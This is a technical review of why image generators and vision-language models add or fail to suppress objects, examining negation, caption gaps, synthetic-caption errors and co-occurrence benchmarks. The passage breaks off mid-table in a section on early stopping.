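Models do badly at leaving out objects that a prompt forbids, and these errors can't be defended as reasonable ways to complete the scene. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) paired prompts that request something with prompts that rule it out, such as an ambulance on a rural road and the same road without one. Where possible, they generated both images from the same seed. All three openly available models in their comparison drew the ambulance both times.

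In a human study, annotators looked at images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, two recent open models, without seeing the prompts. They saw the forbidden content in 87.3% of the images made from negated prompts. In just 6.2% of the pairs, the model clearly showed the target when asked and clearly left it out when told to. It did the reverse in only 3 of 600 cases. So the models mostly draw the named thing either way, rather than confusing the two instructions.

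The 87.3% combines prompts that negated objects, such as "no birds", with prompts that negated properties or relations, such as an "uncovered" fish tank or an object "not on the table". It also relies on a cutoff at the middle of the rating scale, which Gautam and colleagues chose after looking at the results. Under their stricter original cutoff, annotators judged the target absent in 8.2% of cases, with the remainder somewhere in between.

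To compare more models, Gautam and colleagues used automatic detectors that score how strongly the target appears in each image, from 0 to 1:

sensitivity = score with the positive prompt − score with the negated prompt

| Model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 |
| Midjourney v7 ("no" and "not" prompts only) | 0.027 |
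| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 |

A perfect model would score 1 in principle, but these detectors gave an average of only about 0.64 even when the open models were asked for the target. The low scores therefore partly reflect weak detectors. The automatic labels also agreed poorly with the human ones (Cohen's κ = 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement). GPT-Image-1.5 still did better when all the models received identical prompts, but no annotators checked its images.

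All three open models scored lower on prompts with "no" or "not" than on prompts that used an opposite, such as "dirty" in place of "clean". An opposite describes what to draw, whereas "no birds" names only what to leave out, so "an empty sky" should work better than "a sky with no birds".

In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with properties. They tested eleven model configurations on prompts such as "a non-red cup", and an image could pass only if it showed the cup. Accuracy on colour was 85.0% when the prompt requested a colour but only 31.3% when it ruled one out. If a model had ignored "non-red" and picked one of the ten colours at random, about nine cups in ten would have passed. The low score suggests that naming a colour to exclude it makes that colour more likely.

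The same could be true of birds, since the word "birds" gives cross-attention a bird vector even when "no" comes before it. Checking this would require comparing images generated from "an airplane in the sky with no birds" with images generated from "an airplane in the sky". Gautam and colleagues compared negated prompts only with prompts for images containing the target, so their results can't show whether saying "no birds" is worse than not mentioning birds.

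The text encoder may contribute to the problem, because CLIP models handle negated captions badly. But when Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained on negation, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The denoiser also has to use what the encoder provides, and its training captions contain few examples of negation because people rarely list what a photograph doesn't contain.

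### Birds that the captions leave out

Captions also don't list everything an image contains. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper behind the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI's Betker, Goh and colleagues point out that human captions tend to leave out background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen or a stop sign by a sidewalk. *DOS* (2025) reports that over 63% of the training captions it analysed had fewer than three noun phrases. If airplane pictures show birds that the captions don't name, the model can learn the birds as part of what "airplane" looks like.

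The size of this effect depends on how often the captions omit the birds. Suppose again that 10% of airplane pictures contain birds. Every picture without birds has the caption "an airplane in the sky", and so does a fraction u of those with birds. The idealised guidance formula then gives

odds of a bird = (1/9) × u^w

| Bird pictures whose captions omit the birds (u) | Birds in generated images, no added guidance (w = 1) | Birds in generated images, w = 3 |
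|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 0.01% |

If training captions nearly always mention visible birds, a prompt that doesn't mention birds implies a sky without them, and guidance strengthens that implication. Guidance can't help if captions never mention birds, because the word's absence then gives no information about whether birds are present. The calculation assumes that a model learns the frequencies exactly and that guidance follows the ideal formula, but neither assumption holds in practice.

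Zheng and colleagues tested what happens to details that captions never mention. They trained text-to-video models on clips of moving letters, so that they knew every property of every clip. In one experiment, they deleted only the letters' colours from the captions. The training clips used ten colours equally often, but the models produced some colours more often than others. Which colours these were varied across four training runs that differed only in their random seed. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 0.099, about what results if one colour rises from 10% to 25% of all letters and the others fall equally.

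Size drifted less, with a divergence of 0.029. Direction hardly drifted at all, because the model could work it out from each letter's start and end positions, which the captions still gave. Unnamed birds might likewise cause less trouble when the rest of the caption implies them, as "a busy wetland" does. Although the experiment concerns properties of letters rather than extra objects, it suggests that the 10% in the first row of the table is a simplification, and that a model may produce too many birds or too few, depending on the training run.

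### What recaptioning experiments measured

The natural remedy is to write better captions. Betker and colleagues trained one captioning model to describe the main subject of an image in a short sentence, and another version to also describe the surroundings, background, text and style. They then trained three otherwise identical image generators, one on the original captions, one on 95% short synthetic captions, and one on 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Training used about a billion images per generator, counting repeats.

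Betker and colleagues scored 50,000 images from each generator by the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption. Training on either kind of synthetic caption improved the score slightly when the test prompts were original captions. The improvement was much clearer when the prompts were long descriptions. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% descriptive captions and 5% original ones.

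This is good evidence that fuller captions help a generator draw what the prompt asks for, but it is little evidence about unrequested objects. A picture of an airplane with a few stray birds is still a close match for "an airplane in the sky", because CLIP can match the picture to the caption from the airplane alone. The paper's other tests, such as whether objects have the requested colour or shape, also concern what the prompt mentions.

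Recaptioning also creates a problem with short prompts. A generator trained on long descriptions works best with long descriptions, so Betker and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand users' prompts. In one example, the user's prompt is a badly misspelled description of a small vessel moving by oars, sails or an engine, and the expanded version adds a lake, a warm sun and "birds fly overhead". The user never asked for birds, but the image generator is right to draw them because they are in the prompt it receives. Anyone counting unrequested objects therefore has to check the original and expanded prompts separately.

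Without expansion, a short prompt resembles the 5% of original captions left in the training data. These captions are the most likely to omit birds that appear in their images, so the generator could still add birds when a prompt doesn't mention them.

More recent work separates two qualities of a caption. Coverage is how much of the picture it mentions, and precision is how much of what it mentions is right. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, had ten captioning models describe the same images, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image on each set of captions. Nothing else differed between the runs. They fitted the results with

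generation score = β₀ + β_C × coverage + β_P × precision

Each additional point of precision was associated with an increase of 0.19 points for Stable Diffusion and 0.24 points for Qwen-Image, both statistically significant. Coverage had no significant effect on either model.

This result is only weak evidence against the idea that incomplete captions cause trouble. The three benchmarks behind the generation score test whether the image contains the requested objects, properties and relations. They don't count unrequested objects, which better coverage is expected to reduce. The statistical result is also fragile because there are only ten captioners, and two from the same family had by far the lowest precision (45% and 50%) and the lowest generation scores. Among the other eight, coverage and precision mostly rise together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

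Zheng and colleagues varied the two qualities in their letter captions, training 35 models with different mixtures of wrong and missing details. Picture quality fell by almost the same amount whether only 30% of the details were right or only 30% were present. Most of the loss from wrong details came when the share of correct details fell from 99% to 95%. Missing details clearly reduced quality, unlike in *CAPEval*, perhaps because *CAPEval* only fine-tuned generators that had already learned from other captions, whereas these models were trained from scratch. Zheng and colleagues measured picture quality only where the letters should have been, so they would have missed an extra letter elsewhere in the image.

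*i1* (2026) describes a different mismatch. Training programs often crop images to a square, so a caption written for the full picture can name an object that the crop removed. To avoid this, its developers crop the images before captioning them. A caption that names extra objects has nearly the opposite effect on a generator from one that leaves objects out.

### When models write the training captions

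Synthetic captions carry the captioning model's mistakes into the next model's training data. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that mid-sized vision-language models miscount objects and invent properties, and that the image generator inherits these errors. Betker and colleagues kept some human captions in their training data because they worried that the captioning model's subtler habits would be hard to detect in the captions but would become biases in the generator.

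Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, measured how common the mistakes are. They checked 1,000 captions from each of several large synthetic collections:

| Collection | Details per caption | Share of details made up | Captions with nothing made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 6.95 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
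| Capfusion-120M | 2.58 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

That is about 1.7 made-up details per caption in Recap-DataComp-1B and 0.3 in Hunyuan-Recap100M. Zhang and colleagues built the Hunyuan collection themselves, so an independent check would be useful. These details are not limited to objects. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) sorts caption errors into colour, position, quantity and specific features, and finds that the errors make up a small part of the text. It traces some of them to word associations, as when a captioning model identifies envelopes and adds that they are probably for mailing.

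The effect of a made-up object in a caption depends on the kind of model trained on that caption. Suppose a captioning model describes 10,000 airplane pictures, 1,000 of which show birds. It mentions birds in all 1,000 of those captions, but also in 10% of the captions for the other 9,000 pictures. Of the 1,900 captions that mention birds, only 1,000, or 53%, belong to pictures that show any. An image generator trained on these pairs learns that a caption mentioning birds often goes with a picture that has none, so it would tend to leave out birds that a user requests rather than add unrequested ones. Every caption that doesn't mention birds belongs to a picture without them, which should help keep unrequested birds out.

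A new vision-language model trained on the same image-caption pairs learns the opposite. In its training data, 19% of airplane pictures have captions that mention birds, nearly twice the share that actually show birds, and 900 of those captions describe birds in pictures that have none. If that model then writes captions to train another model, the association can grow again without any new photographs of birds. An image generator could also strengthen the association by adding unrequested birds to pictures that later enter a training set.

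In *CAPEval*, Liu and colleagues also trained two kinds of vision-language model on the ten sets of captions and averaged their results on POPE and two other hallucination tests. Caption precision predicted the results better than coverage did (p = 0.124 versus 0.914), but neither reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Their measure of precision also misses many made-up objects. A language model compares each caption with a checklist of facts about the picture, so a made-up object that isn't on the checklist doesn't necessarily lower the score.

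Zhang and colleagues report that training image generators on their cleaner captions lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) by 17.1 points on one set of test images and 13.3 on another. Lower FID is better, but it compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so it can't show whether a particular image contains something the prompt didn't ask for.

### Direct evidence on co-occurrence

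There is less evidence that co-occurrence adds objects to generated images than that it adds them to captions. POPE and CHAIR rely on labelled photographs, and generated images have no labels. The recaptioning studies by Betker, Liu, Zhang and their colleagues measured prompt-following or overall image quality, and the negation benchmarks measured whether images included things the prompt had ruled out. None of this work chose objects by co-occurrence and counted how often they appeared without being requested.

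*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared the objects in images from prompts that differed in gender, distinguishing objects named in the prompt from those the model added. The named objects appeared together in similar ways for every gender, but the added ones varied. Images from gender-neutral prompts were more similar to those from masculine prompts than to those from feminine prompts. Because the comparison changes the gender wording, it is good evidence that a word can bring in objects it doesn't mention. It doesn't establish that co-occurrence in the training data is the cause, because the study didn't vary that data.

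*DOS* looked at training data to study failures on prompts that request several objects. It measured how often two objects share a caption by dividing the number of captions that mention both by the number that mention at least one. Pairs that usually have different backgrounds shared captions much less often than pairs with similar backgrounds, and the paper links this to the difficulty models have in drawing the different-background pairs together. Here a weak association seems to keep a requested object out, which is the reverse of the airplane problem. This evidence is correlational, and the different backgrounds could cause the difficulty by themselves.

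Settling the question would take an experiment like the one with invented surnames, in which researchers plant an association and vary only its strength. The moving-letter clips used by Zheng and colleagues would suit it well. Each letter was chosen independently, so no letter predicted another. Researchers could modify the clips to show a B in half of those that contain an A, never mention the B in the captions, and then ask the trained model for an A alone.

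## How often models make up objects, and how much co-occurrence explains

When Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018, they tested captioning models that wrote about nine words per picture. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the COCO captions named an object that wasn't in the picture. In nearly every model, the most common made-up object was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". The models also tended to add laptops to captions for pictures of cats and chairs to captions for pictures of dogs.

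Rohrbach and colleagues repeated the test on a version of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. The share of captions with a made-up object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown, one of the better models, and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler model. Reliance on familiar pairs would produce such a rise, but the two versions also had different training and test pictures, so unfamiliar pairs may not explain all of it.

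To find out what the errors had in common, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a text-only model on COCO captions and measured how highly it ranked each made-up word, given the words before it. In one example, a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. "Fork" was the text-only model's top prediction, while a model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The researchers then removed parts of the captioning model TopDown step by step. Errors were closer to the text-only model's predictions in versions that made up more objects, and closer to the image-only model's in versions that made up fewer. This correlation covers only five versions of one model, and it can't isolate the effect of co-occurrence, because a text-only model learns grammar and stock phrases as well as which objects go together.

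### Captions by recent models

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, had four open models describe the same 500 COCO pictures in up to 512 tokens each:

| Model | Average length (tokens) | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-s without known miscounts | CHAIR-i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 118 | 50.0% | 49.4% | 14.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 188 | 34.4% | 26.6% | 7.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 402 | 57.8% | 46.0% | 9.5% | 78.8% |
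| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 437 | 58.0% | 46.4% | 11.0% | 79.5% |

These rates are not comparable with those of 2018, because a caption of several hundred tokens has many more chances to include an error than one of nine words. The four models' captions also differ in length, but this affects the comparison less than the token counts suggest. Qwen3-VL wrote more than three times as much text as LLaVA-1.5, but both named about 3.3 of COCO's 80 kinds of object per picture, counting each kind once per caption. CHAIR therefore had no more objects to check in Qwen3-VL's captions.

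CHAIR's word matching also penalises the newer models more. It counts the colour orange as the fruit, reduces "seated" and "tied" to the objects "seat" and "tie", and treats "no dog" as a claim that there is a dog. Wang and Lai traced 127 of Qwen3-VL's 440 apparent errors to these three faults, but only 9 of LLaVA-1.5's 431. With those errors removed, about 26% of the different objects LLaVA-1.5 named were made up, compared with 13% for Qwen2.5-VL, 21% for Qwen3-VL and 22% for Qwen3.5. These shares are higher than CHAIR-i, probably because CHAIR-i counts repeated mentions and captions repeat real objects more often.

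Even the corrected figures may be too high, because COCO's labels and captions both miss some real objects. A model that mentions those objects is counted as making them up, so a more observant model would score worse.

On AMBER, a benchmark with its own list of objects, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL had almost the same share of made-up mentions (7.7% and 7.6%). Qwen3-VL named 75% of the objects present, compared with 52% for LLaVA-1.5. Its captions were also three times as long, and 60% of them contained at least one error, compared with 36% of LLaVA-1.5's.

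The available figures for OpenAI's and Google's models come from different kinds of test. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an overall hallucination rate across questions about objects, instructions and knowledge. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5, 27.7% for GPT-5.2, 32.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 32.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the newer GPT and Gemini versions did little or no better than their predecessors. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models on several pictures at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 64.4% of the time and GPT-5 63.1%, against an average of 36.1% for 29 models.

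Neither result measures the share of captions that contain a made-up object, and both tests predate the current flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Scores called CHAIR are also not always comparable. For example, *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 mini among other models, defines CHAIR-s as a rate per sentence, and it calculates CHAIR-i for each picture and then averages the results.

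### False detections of common companions

None of these rates separates co-occurrence from other causes. POPE's three settings offer a rough way to do so. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, ran 17 open models on it. The table gives the share of absent objects that a model wrongly reported as present, for four of the models and for all 17 together:

| Model | Random objects | Common objects | Frequent companions |
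|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 4.0% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.2% | 14.5% | 23.1% |
| Average of 17 models | 2.8% | 9.1% | 14.7% |

The models wrongly reported objects that often appear with something in the image five times as often as random objects. But much of that difference also appears for objects that are simply common. Only the remaining 5.6 percentage points, or 38% of the false detections of frequently paired objects, depend on the particular pairing. This estimate could be too low, because common objects also often appear with nearly everything.

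The estimate could also be too high, because the labels are least reliable where co-occurrence is strongest. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 pictures. Of the randomly chosen objects that POPE treats as absent, 0.3% were visible and 1.3% were ambiguous. For objects chosen because they often appear with others in the picture, the figures were 2.2% and 7.3%. COCO's annotators had missed people behind glass and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw, for example, so a model can be marked wrong for correctly reporting an object.

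The labels for present objects were worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. COCO had recorded a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions. Ovis2-8B's false-detection rate on random objects then rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the test now included lookalikes such as the scooter. Its average rate in the two harder settings fell from 6.9% to 6.2%, so the gap between random and harder questions shrank by more than a third. In three other models, the gap shrank by between a third and a half. After the correction, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth in the ranking by F1.

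Label errors matter more as models improve, because the models make fewer real mistakes. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked 137 objects that PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, had apparently made up on POPE. The object was visible in 25.5% of cases and its presence was ambiguous in another 22.6%. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture. Of 234 such answers that POPE counted as wrong, 137 were right under the corrected labels and 41 were removed as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors.

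POPE's yes-or-no questions can also miss errors that appear in captions. When Wang and Lai asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL in separate questions about objects the models had made up while captioning, the models correctly said that 44% to 62% of those objects were not in the image.

### The same question with and without the cue

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) kept the question fixed and varied the picture, the reverse of POPE. The researchers used GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear with each kind of object (cues), such as a road with a fire hydrant, and then to remove unsuitable ones. An object detector ranked pictures without a hydrant by how clearly they showed a road. The researchers then asked each model, in three wordings, whether there was a hydrant in each of the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked COCO pictures, or 50 of each for ImageNet. They repeated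 this for every cue and kept the one with the largest effect. For birds, LLaVA's strongest cue was a bird feeder.

The table shows how often the models reported the absent object, averaged over the kinds of object:

| Model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
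| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold increase. That fits the ImageNet results, where the ratio ranges from about 10 to 26. On COCO, the ratio is between 5 and 8 for four of the models and reaches 23 only for Qwen3.5, whose rate without the cue is close to zero.

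These ratios are upper estimates. Choosing the cue with the largest gap and then measuring that gap on the same pictures exaggerates the gap, although a comparison with random rankings suggests the effect isn't just chance. The pictures also differ in more than the cue, since a picture with a road usually contains other parts of a street. A picture of a street is also more likely than one of a kitchen to contain a hydrant that the annotators missed. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO often leaves them unlabelled, but other objects may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

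A large ratio doesn't mean that the cue explains most errors, because the cue may be rare. If R is the ratio and p is the share of object-free pictures that contain the cue, the share of all false detections due to the cue is

share = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

This calculation assumes that the cue causes the whole difference. With R = 8, about the value for LLaVA-1.6 on COCO, a cue in 5% of pictures would explain 26% of the false detections, and a cue in 30% of pictures would explain 68%. SpurLens estimates R at the two extremes of its ranking but doesn't estimate p, the share of pictures that contain the cue, so its results aren't enough to calculate the share of all false detections that the cue explains.

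In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used pictures that contained the object, but deleted the patches showing it before the vision encoder processed them. Three open models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of the COCO pictures with a strong cue, and in 15% to 16% of those without one. Here the cue roughly doubled the rate, perhaps because a gap in the picture is a sign that something is missing, as with the black rectangles in POPEv2. Two of the models also reported objects in completely black pictures, 4.0% and 5.5% of the time.

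### Replacing one companion

Editing pictures comes closer to testing cause and effect. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 757 COCO pictures and used an image generator to replace one object with another that rarely appears in that setting. In their main example, a bear replaces a person on skis. They discarded poor results by hand, leaving 1,387 edited pictures, and asked nine models about absent objects that often accompany the replaced one, such as a snowboard. If the person had been causing false detections of a snowboard, those detections should drop once the bear is there.

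| Model | False detections, original picture | False detections, edited picture | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 41% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 26% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 13% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4% |
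| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 21% |

The rate fell in every model, but only slightly in most. With 2,774 questions per condition, a fall of 0.3 points is about eight answers. The median relative fall was 13%, much less than the SpurLens ratios would suggest. One reason is that the edit removes only one co-occurring object and leaves the rest of the scene. After the person is removed, for example, the skis and snow are still cues for a snowboard. Causal-HalBench therefore measures the effect of one object in a familiar setting, whereas SpurLens compares pictures whose whole settings may differ.

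Xu and colleagues also asked the models about objects that were present. After the edit, the models recognised the unchanged companions, such as the skis, 1.8 to 8.1 points less often. They missed the inserted object in 6.8% to 29.3% of cases. The benchmark reports this second figure as a hallucination rate, but it counts only real objects that a model overlooked. Unnatural edits could contribute to both results.

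The edited pictures appeared to cause more errors in open-ended captions. For Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR-s was 44.1% over the whole collection and 54.7% on the edited pictures alone. Xu and colleagues see this as further evidence that models rely on co-occurrence. But a CHAIR score doesn't show whether a model inferred a person from the skis or mistook a badly drawn bear for a person. The original human captions also no longer describe the edited scene.

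They also suggest that newer models may be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-VL was poor at recognising inserted objects. A general tendency to answer "no" explains that result at least as well. Before any editing, Qwen2.5-VL recognised only 70% of the companion objects that were present but correctly rejected 97.6% of the absent objects.

### Collections of known failures

Two other projects started with models' errors and looked for the causes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that might come from a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without. They kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate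 with the cue, which left 124 patterns. A third of these involve objects that often appear together, as when a model mislabels someone walking with ski poles as skiing, and 37% involve a model focusing on the most prominent thing in the picture.

Fifteen models answered the original questions, the questions about generated pictures with the cue, and ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Guessing would score 40.7%.

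| Model | Original 124 questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions, but low scores were likely because the questions were selected from ones GPT-4o had failed, and models with similar training tend to share errors. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and the models scored between 23% and 51% on them. The questions about these pictures may still be harder than the ordinary ones for reasons other than the cue.

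Only 1.1% of GPT-4o's original errors passed every step of the selection process, and about 0.4% passed and involved co-occurring objects. These figures are lower bounds, because GPT-4o did the first round of selection and the final rule required a large effect. They also cover all kinds of questions, including many unrelated to whether an object is present.

Augustin and colleagues searched for failures on a much larger scale, covering 380 kinds of object and using ReLAION-5B, a public collection of billions of pictures from the web. For each object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes without the object that were likely to fool a vision-language model. A second version of the method generated pictures from these descriptions and adjusted each one until the model under test reported the object but a separate object detector did not. The researchers then retrieved similar real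 pictures, kept those that produced the same disagreement, and looked for more pictures like them.

For PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, this produced more than 19,000 clusters of pictures that trigger a false detection, about 950,000 pictures in all. In a manual check of 3,800 pictures found for PaliGemma, 5.2% did contain the object, 7.8% were ambiguous, and the other 87% were real errors. The clusters show that similar pictures trigger these errors repeatedly.

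Many of the clusters DASH found fit co-occurrence. PaliGemma falsely detected a cello in pictures of sheet music, a ptarmigan on empty mountainsides, and baumkuchen (a German layered cake) beside Christmas decorations. In clusters that don't fit, it detected leopards in pictures of beads, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT detected a dam in cartoons of frogs, pictures of bare feet and a picture of a park bench. Augustin and colleagues speculate that the beads could be related to "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern, but most of the odd cases have no obvious explanation. A false detection can therefore be systematic without coming from any pair of objects that often appear together. DASH doesn't measure what share of the clusters fit co-occurrence, and because it searches for failures, it can't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

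The pictures also triggered the same false detections in models that were not used in the search, on average 60% of the time in one model, 18% to 19% in two sizes of Qwen2-VL, and 11% in Llama 3.2. Either shared training data or shared components would produce such a pattern. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT use the same vision encoder and training procedure but different language models. Among pictures found with PaliGemma, 43% to 49% triggered the false detection in the version built on Vicuna, compared with 22% to 26% in the version built on Llama. In another family of models, replacing a CLIP encoder with SigLIP lowered the average from 60% to 43%. Both the encoder and the language model therefore affect the error, though part of each difference reflects how readily a model answers "yes". The versions that made fewer false detections also recognised fewer real objects.

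Augustin and colleagues built a harder benchmark, DASH-B, from pictures that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. Four other models correctly answered "no" to 41% to 77% of its questions about absent objects. Three of those four have complete POPE results, and they correctly answered "no" to 95% to 97% of such questions on POPE. A model can therefore score high on POPE and still make many errors on pictures outside COCO.

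### Whether larger models rely less on co-occurrence

Size made little difference in DASH, where the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL wrongly reported objects in nearly the same share of pictures. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. These models match pictures to short texts and do not write captions, so the study measures classification and does not report how often models make up objects.

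Three tests posed increasing difficulty. ImageNet measures ordinary recognition. CelebA tests whether a model can recognise blond hair on men, who are rarely blond in its pictures. UrbanCars tests whether it can classify a car as a city or country type when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, suggest the opposite. For the last two, the score is the accuracy on the group of pictures that the model handles worst. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the size of the model and of its training data:

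| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Correlations across such different models can mislead, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the encoder changed. On average, the larger model did 2.6 points better on ImageNet, but 0.6 points worse on the hardest group in CelebA and 4.2 points worse on the hardest group in UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 improvements and 13 declines, so they are stronger evidence that a larger encoder doesn't reliably help than that it hurts.

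The choice of training data appeared to matter more. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% on the hardest UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different model designs, which may explain part of it.

For models that write answers, it may matter which component is made larger. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 list objects likely to accompany a scene, then used edited pictures to test whether models would wrongly report them. They conclude that adding parameters has only a limited effect overall, but that larger and better-trained language models specifically reduce co-occurrence errors. Stronger vision encoders and higher resolution mainly helped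 with objects that look alike. This fits the account in which the language model must weigh a scene's associations against what the picture shows.

### Test pictures that models may have seen in training

Most of these rates were measured on COCO, whose pictures have been public for more than a decade. Its 2017 release also moved most of the 2014 validation pictures into the training set. A model trained on the 2017 training set may therefore have seen many of the pictures in a test drawn from the 2014 validation set, such as Wang and Lai's 500 pictures.

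Of the models Rohrbach and colleagues tested, only Neural Baby Talk made up objects less often when the pairs of objects were unfamiliar, in 6.2% of captions instead of 7.4%. They warned that the comparison was not fair, because the model's object detector had trained on the test pictures.

Training on a benchmark's pictures could raise or lower the measured rate of made-up objects. In the POPEv2 experiments, LLaVA-1.5 seemed to do worse on masked pictures from its training data than on new ones. Causal-HalBench creates new pictures, but only by editing ones from COCO, and models may also have trained on the web pictures in DASH.

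## Whether stopping training earlier reduces the error, and what detail it costs

Martin Anderson claimed on the technology site Unite.AI in September 2025 that a model trained for less time has less entangled concepts but also produces less detail. He cites no experiment to support this. Such a model might, for example, associate airplanes with birds less strongly. If he is right, made-up objects should become more common as training goes on, and so should correct details, such as real objects in a caption or fine features in a generated picture.

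Whether stopping training earlier is likely to reduce the error depends on what the model can do when training begins. A model that starts from random weights still has to learn to tell airplanes from birds, so stopping early could leave the two less clearly separated. An image generator that already draws both well can lose that separation when someone fine-tunes it on five photographs. A vision-language model at the start of instruction tuning is in between, because its encoder and language model have already been trained but its projector hasn't.

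### Training from scratch

A small calculation shows why early stopping could make entanglement worse. Suppose a linear layer has to read the strengths of two concepts, "table" and "chair", which each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ in the training data. The layer starts with all its weights at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared error of its readings. After training time t, a picture with only a table, at strength 1, gives these readings:

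table reading = 1 − ½ [ e^(−(1−ρ)t) + e^(−(1+ρ)t) ]

chair reading = ½ [ e^(−(1−ρ)t) − e^(−(1+ρ)t) ]

The layer learns what tables and chairs have in common at the rate 1 + ρ and what distinguishes them at the rate 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is 0.8, it learns what they have in common nine times as fast as what distinguishes them.

| Training time | Table reading (should be 1) | Chair reading (should be 0) | Chair reading relative to table reading |
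|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 38% |
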